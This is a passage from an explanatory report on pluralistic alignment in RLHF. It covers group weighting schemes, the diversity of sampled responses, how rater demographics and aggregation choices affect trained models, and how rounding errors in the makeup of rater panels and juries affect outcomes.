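Suppose each group scores 1 when it gets its preferred response and 0 otherwise, and there is no penalty. If A prefers X while B and C prefer Y, the solution gives each response half the time. It does the same if C stands alone against A and B, so C, with 10% of the population, gets its preferred response half the time. Splitting C into two groups with the same opinions doesn't change the result, though it would under equal shares. But adding a tiny group with very different views can change the whole policy.

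Group size matters again when the developer has to estimate the reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an earlier test with movie reviews, in which the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data fell, and brought the two groups close to parity only when that share was about 20% or more. A group the size of C would be well below that. Their alternative trains most of the reward model on everyone's ratings and learns only a small set of weights for each group, much like partial pooling. It improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

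Comparing groups' rewards also requires a common scale. Pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one group's reward model would fit its comparisons equally well if 5 were added to every score. That change could alter which group counts as the worst off.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also separate distinct preference patterns when learning rewards. In a controlled test, this reduced the gap between the best-aligned and worst-aligned groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

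A less drastic option is to set a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize total welfare subject to this floor, and show that doing so amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The extra weight therefore depends on how the model affects people rather than on population figures. They tested the approach on 2,387 raters from Community Alignment. Ordinary RLHF left some raters worse off than choosing between responses at random would have. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with most others'.

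### Ratings of nearly identical responses

None of these methods can recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. If both responses to a question about grief are secular, a religious rater's choice between them does not show whether they would have preferred a prayer, even if that choice is counted six times.

Zhang and colleagues measured this problem before collecting Community Alignment. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favorite from four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers prepared responses that differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression.

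People's choices covered the whole range in every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly every model's average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure covers just two dimensions of values and depends on GPT-4o's judgments, which matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time.

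Developers usually generate the responses for a comparison by sampling the same model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A set of four such responses included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. More randomness did not reliably raise these figures, but asking a model to write four responses together and make their values diverse raised them to 60% and 53%.

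They also tested whether models could learn each kind of value from the prompts in PRISM. An AI judge labeled every comparison according to just one kind, such as traditional values, which is like giving one group all the places on the panel. Yet models fine-tuned on ordinary sampled responses beat their original versions about half the time, no better than chance, even when those responses came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied responses, they won about 70–90% of the time.

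Sana and colleagues used PRISM's original responses for their sortition experiments, so a lack of variety in those responses may help explain why weighting the full pool improved their models so little. A developer should check how much the responses differ before spending much effort on the mix of raters.

### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* measured how much the choice of group changes a model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They trained seven models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal amounts of data from the two groups being compared. They also varied the rating scale, how they handled disagreement, and the training algorithm. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models'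 responses.

Each row of the table gives the average difference between two options, in the study's units. The first option always had lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness.

| Options compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
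| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings or unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training algorithm | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

Replacing every male rater with a female one had slightly less effect on toxicity than switching from a two-point to a five-point scale. How disagreement was handled mattered more than twice as much. Majority voting leaves one record per response instead of about three, but the smaller dataset does not explain its poor result, because averaging the ratings also leaves one record per response and reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all. Majority voting discards minority opinions before training begins, so a group can have its full number of raters and still lose much of its influence.

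GPT-4o-mini's scores do not show that one group gives better feedback. Black participants rated the same responses 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, so the two groups may understand emotional awareness differently, and the model's scoring may be closer to White participants' understanding of it. The model's scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but that doesn't establish whose standard is right.

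### How well demographics predict ratings

A demographic target helps only if people in different groups tend to rate differently. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, such as judging whether a comment was offensive. Some versions received only the text, and others also received either the rater's age, gender, race and education or the rater's identification number.

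For raters whose other answers were in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat, and each rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement. The gains from demographics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them. All the raters lived in the US, and the data did not include their politics or religion.

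Other work suggests the same. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which demographics, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences among raters. In *PluriHarms* (2026), demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings of how harmful AI responses were. Including interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%.

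*PluriHarms* defends these low figures on the grounds that most of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which no fact about a rater could explain. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) argues that earlier work missed effects by testing one attribute at a time, and reports that combinations of attributes contribute substantially. But Orlikowski and colleagues used four attributes together. They also cite a 2023 study in which demographics predicted ratings better than raters' ID numbers did, so how well demographics predict ratings may depend on the dataset and the model.

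Groups can really differ even when group membership is a weak predictor of individual answers. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly. If group membership explains 2.3% of the variance, the groups differ by 15 percentage points, with about 58% of one and 42% of the other saying yes, which gives them opposite majorities. HUMAINE's rankings did shift with the age of the people judging. In the running example, where 80% of A, 40% of B and 10% of C prefer X, group membership explains 24% of the variance, so effects calculated from it are probably larger than a developer would see in practice.

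### The size of a one-place error

One place is 0.34% of a panel of 294 and 8.3% of a jury of 12. The table shows how much support for X rises when one place moves from C to A, using the same support rates of 80%, 40% and 10%. The last column gives the typical error due to chance in which individuals fill the places.

| Raters | One place | Change in support for X | Typical error from the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
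| 12 | 8.3% | 5.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 30 | 3.3% | 2.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 145 | 0.7% | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 294 | 0.34% | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |

At every size, the error from the draw is larger than the effect of losing one place. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters, so a lost place matters less by comparison as the number of raters grows. If replacing all the male raters with female ones changes toxicity by 0.035, and the effect is proportional, replacing one rater in 294 would change it by about 0.0001.

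Averages can hide a few large changes. If the whole panel votes on every prompt and the majority decides, one changed vote matters only when the panel is almost tied. If every possible vote count is equally likely, one changed vote reverses the decision on about 1 prompt in 300 with a panel of 294, and about 1 in 13 with a jury of twelve. Standard preference training doesn't use such a vote. It trains one reward model on all the ratings together.

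Systems that use small juries are mostly research prototypes. Jury Learning, a 2022 system described in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, predicts individual raters' labels and combines them in a jury whose demographic makeup the developer sets. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a language model proposes responses, and a jury of 30 reward models ranks them and votes. Each reward model represents one person, so each seat is 3.3% of the jury.

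Freedman tested the system with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and drew each jury 200 times. For a question about marriage, a jury with equal numbers from each century chose different responses under different voting rules. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular option, the most common winner won only 41% of the draws. The groups' shares were the same in every draw, so the winner varied because the individual jurors did. Real jurors might differ less than people from three centuries.

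An Alabama paradox can sharply reduce one group's share of a small jury. Under the largest-remainder method, when the jury grows from 14 to 15, group C drops from two jurors to one, and its share falls from 14.3% to 6.7%. If each group votes as a bloc, C still decides every question that divides A and B, so the loss doesn't change any outcome. But when a jury grows from five to six, A and B go from two jurors each to three, and C loses its only juror. Every disagreement between A and B then ends in a tie.
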